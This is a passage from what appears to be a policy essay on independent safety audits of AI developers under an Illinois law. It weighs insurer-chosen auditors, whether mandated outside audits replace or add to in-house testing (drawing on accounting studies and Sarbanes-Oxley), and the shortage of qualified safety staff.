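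An insurer could also choose the auditor. The accounting professor Joshua Ronen proposed this for company accounts in 2002, reasoning that an insurer that pays when the accounts are wrong will want a strict audit. If an insurer would owe $500 million after an accident, and a good audit would lead to repairs that cut the yearly chance of one from 4% to 2%, the audit is worth $10 million a year to the insurer. But if $500 million is the policy's limit, the insurer would lose no more than that in a disaster that did $50 billion of damage, so it would pay for less auditing than the public needs. Brundage and colleagues ask governments to settle which AI risks insurance has to cover, and insurers couldn't take on much of this role before that.

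### In-house teams under compulsory audit

A developer that has to pay for outside tests might run fewer of its own. Suppose a law required eight outside tests a year, each as expensive and as useful to the developer as an in-house test. A developer that wanted 10 tests a year would cut its in-house tests from 10 to two. The public would gain independent results but no extra testing.

Research on company accounts offers mixed evidence on whether internal and external audits replace each other. Internal auditors are employees who check a company's records and controls, and external auditors come from an accounting firm. Peter Carey, Roger Simnett and George Tanewski (2000) studied Australian family businesses, which weren't required to have either. Those that used one tended not to use the other, so their owners seem to have treated the two as substitutes. Among large American companies, William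 Felix, Audrey Gramling and Mario Maletta (2001) found that external auditors charged less when internal auditors contributed more to the audit. But Jenny Goodwin-Stewart and Pamela Kent (2006) found higher external fees at Australian listed companies that made more use of internal audit. Companies that care about controls, or have more to control, may buy more of both.

These results concern fees or voluntary audits, so they can't show directly what a new legal duty would do. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 provides closer evidence. It required executives to report on their companies' internal controls and external auditors of larger companies to check those reports. Joseph Carcello, Dana Hermanson and K. Raghunandan surveyed 271 mid-sized companies and found that internal audit budgets and staff grew between 2001 and 2002. The law can't explain all of this growth, because its main requirements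 hadn't taken effect by then and the scandals at Enron and WorldCom had frightened many boards. Still, companies were adding internal auditors while they expected stricter outside checks.

Illinois's audit is much more like the Sarbanes-Oxley rules than a quota of outside tests. The auditor examines work the developer has already done, so the developer needs employees to do that work and keep records of it. The Act also requires a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have enough power. So in-house teams will probably grow, at least at companies that now do less than they promised in their frameworks.

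An audited developer might hire more testers and still not do more testing. Suppose a team of 20 testers has to give the auditor complete records, which takes four people's work, and the developer hires two more. The team grows to 22, but only 18 are left to test models. This is the multitask problem again, since an auditor can check records more easily than she can judge how well somebody searched for an unknown danger. A published headcount would show a larger safety team even though testing had fallen.

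Audits may still give in-house testers more influence. In June 2026, OpenAI staff advised against stopping a suspicious evaluation. If they had expected an auditor to read that advice, they might have asked more questions, and a colleague with doubts would have had a reason to write them down. Staff could also write less, as they might if they expected a lawsuit, but an auditor can treat a missing record as a fault in the company's controls.

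The companies and their auditors will hire from the same small group of people. If auditing each of five developers took 10 specialists, the auditors would need 50 people, about 13% of the roughly 373 who worked on safety at the four large Western developers by the outside count. Some could come from universities or accounting firms, but many with the right experience would have to leave in-house teams.
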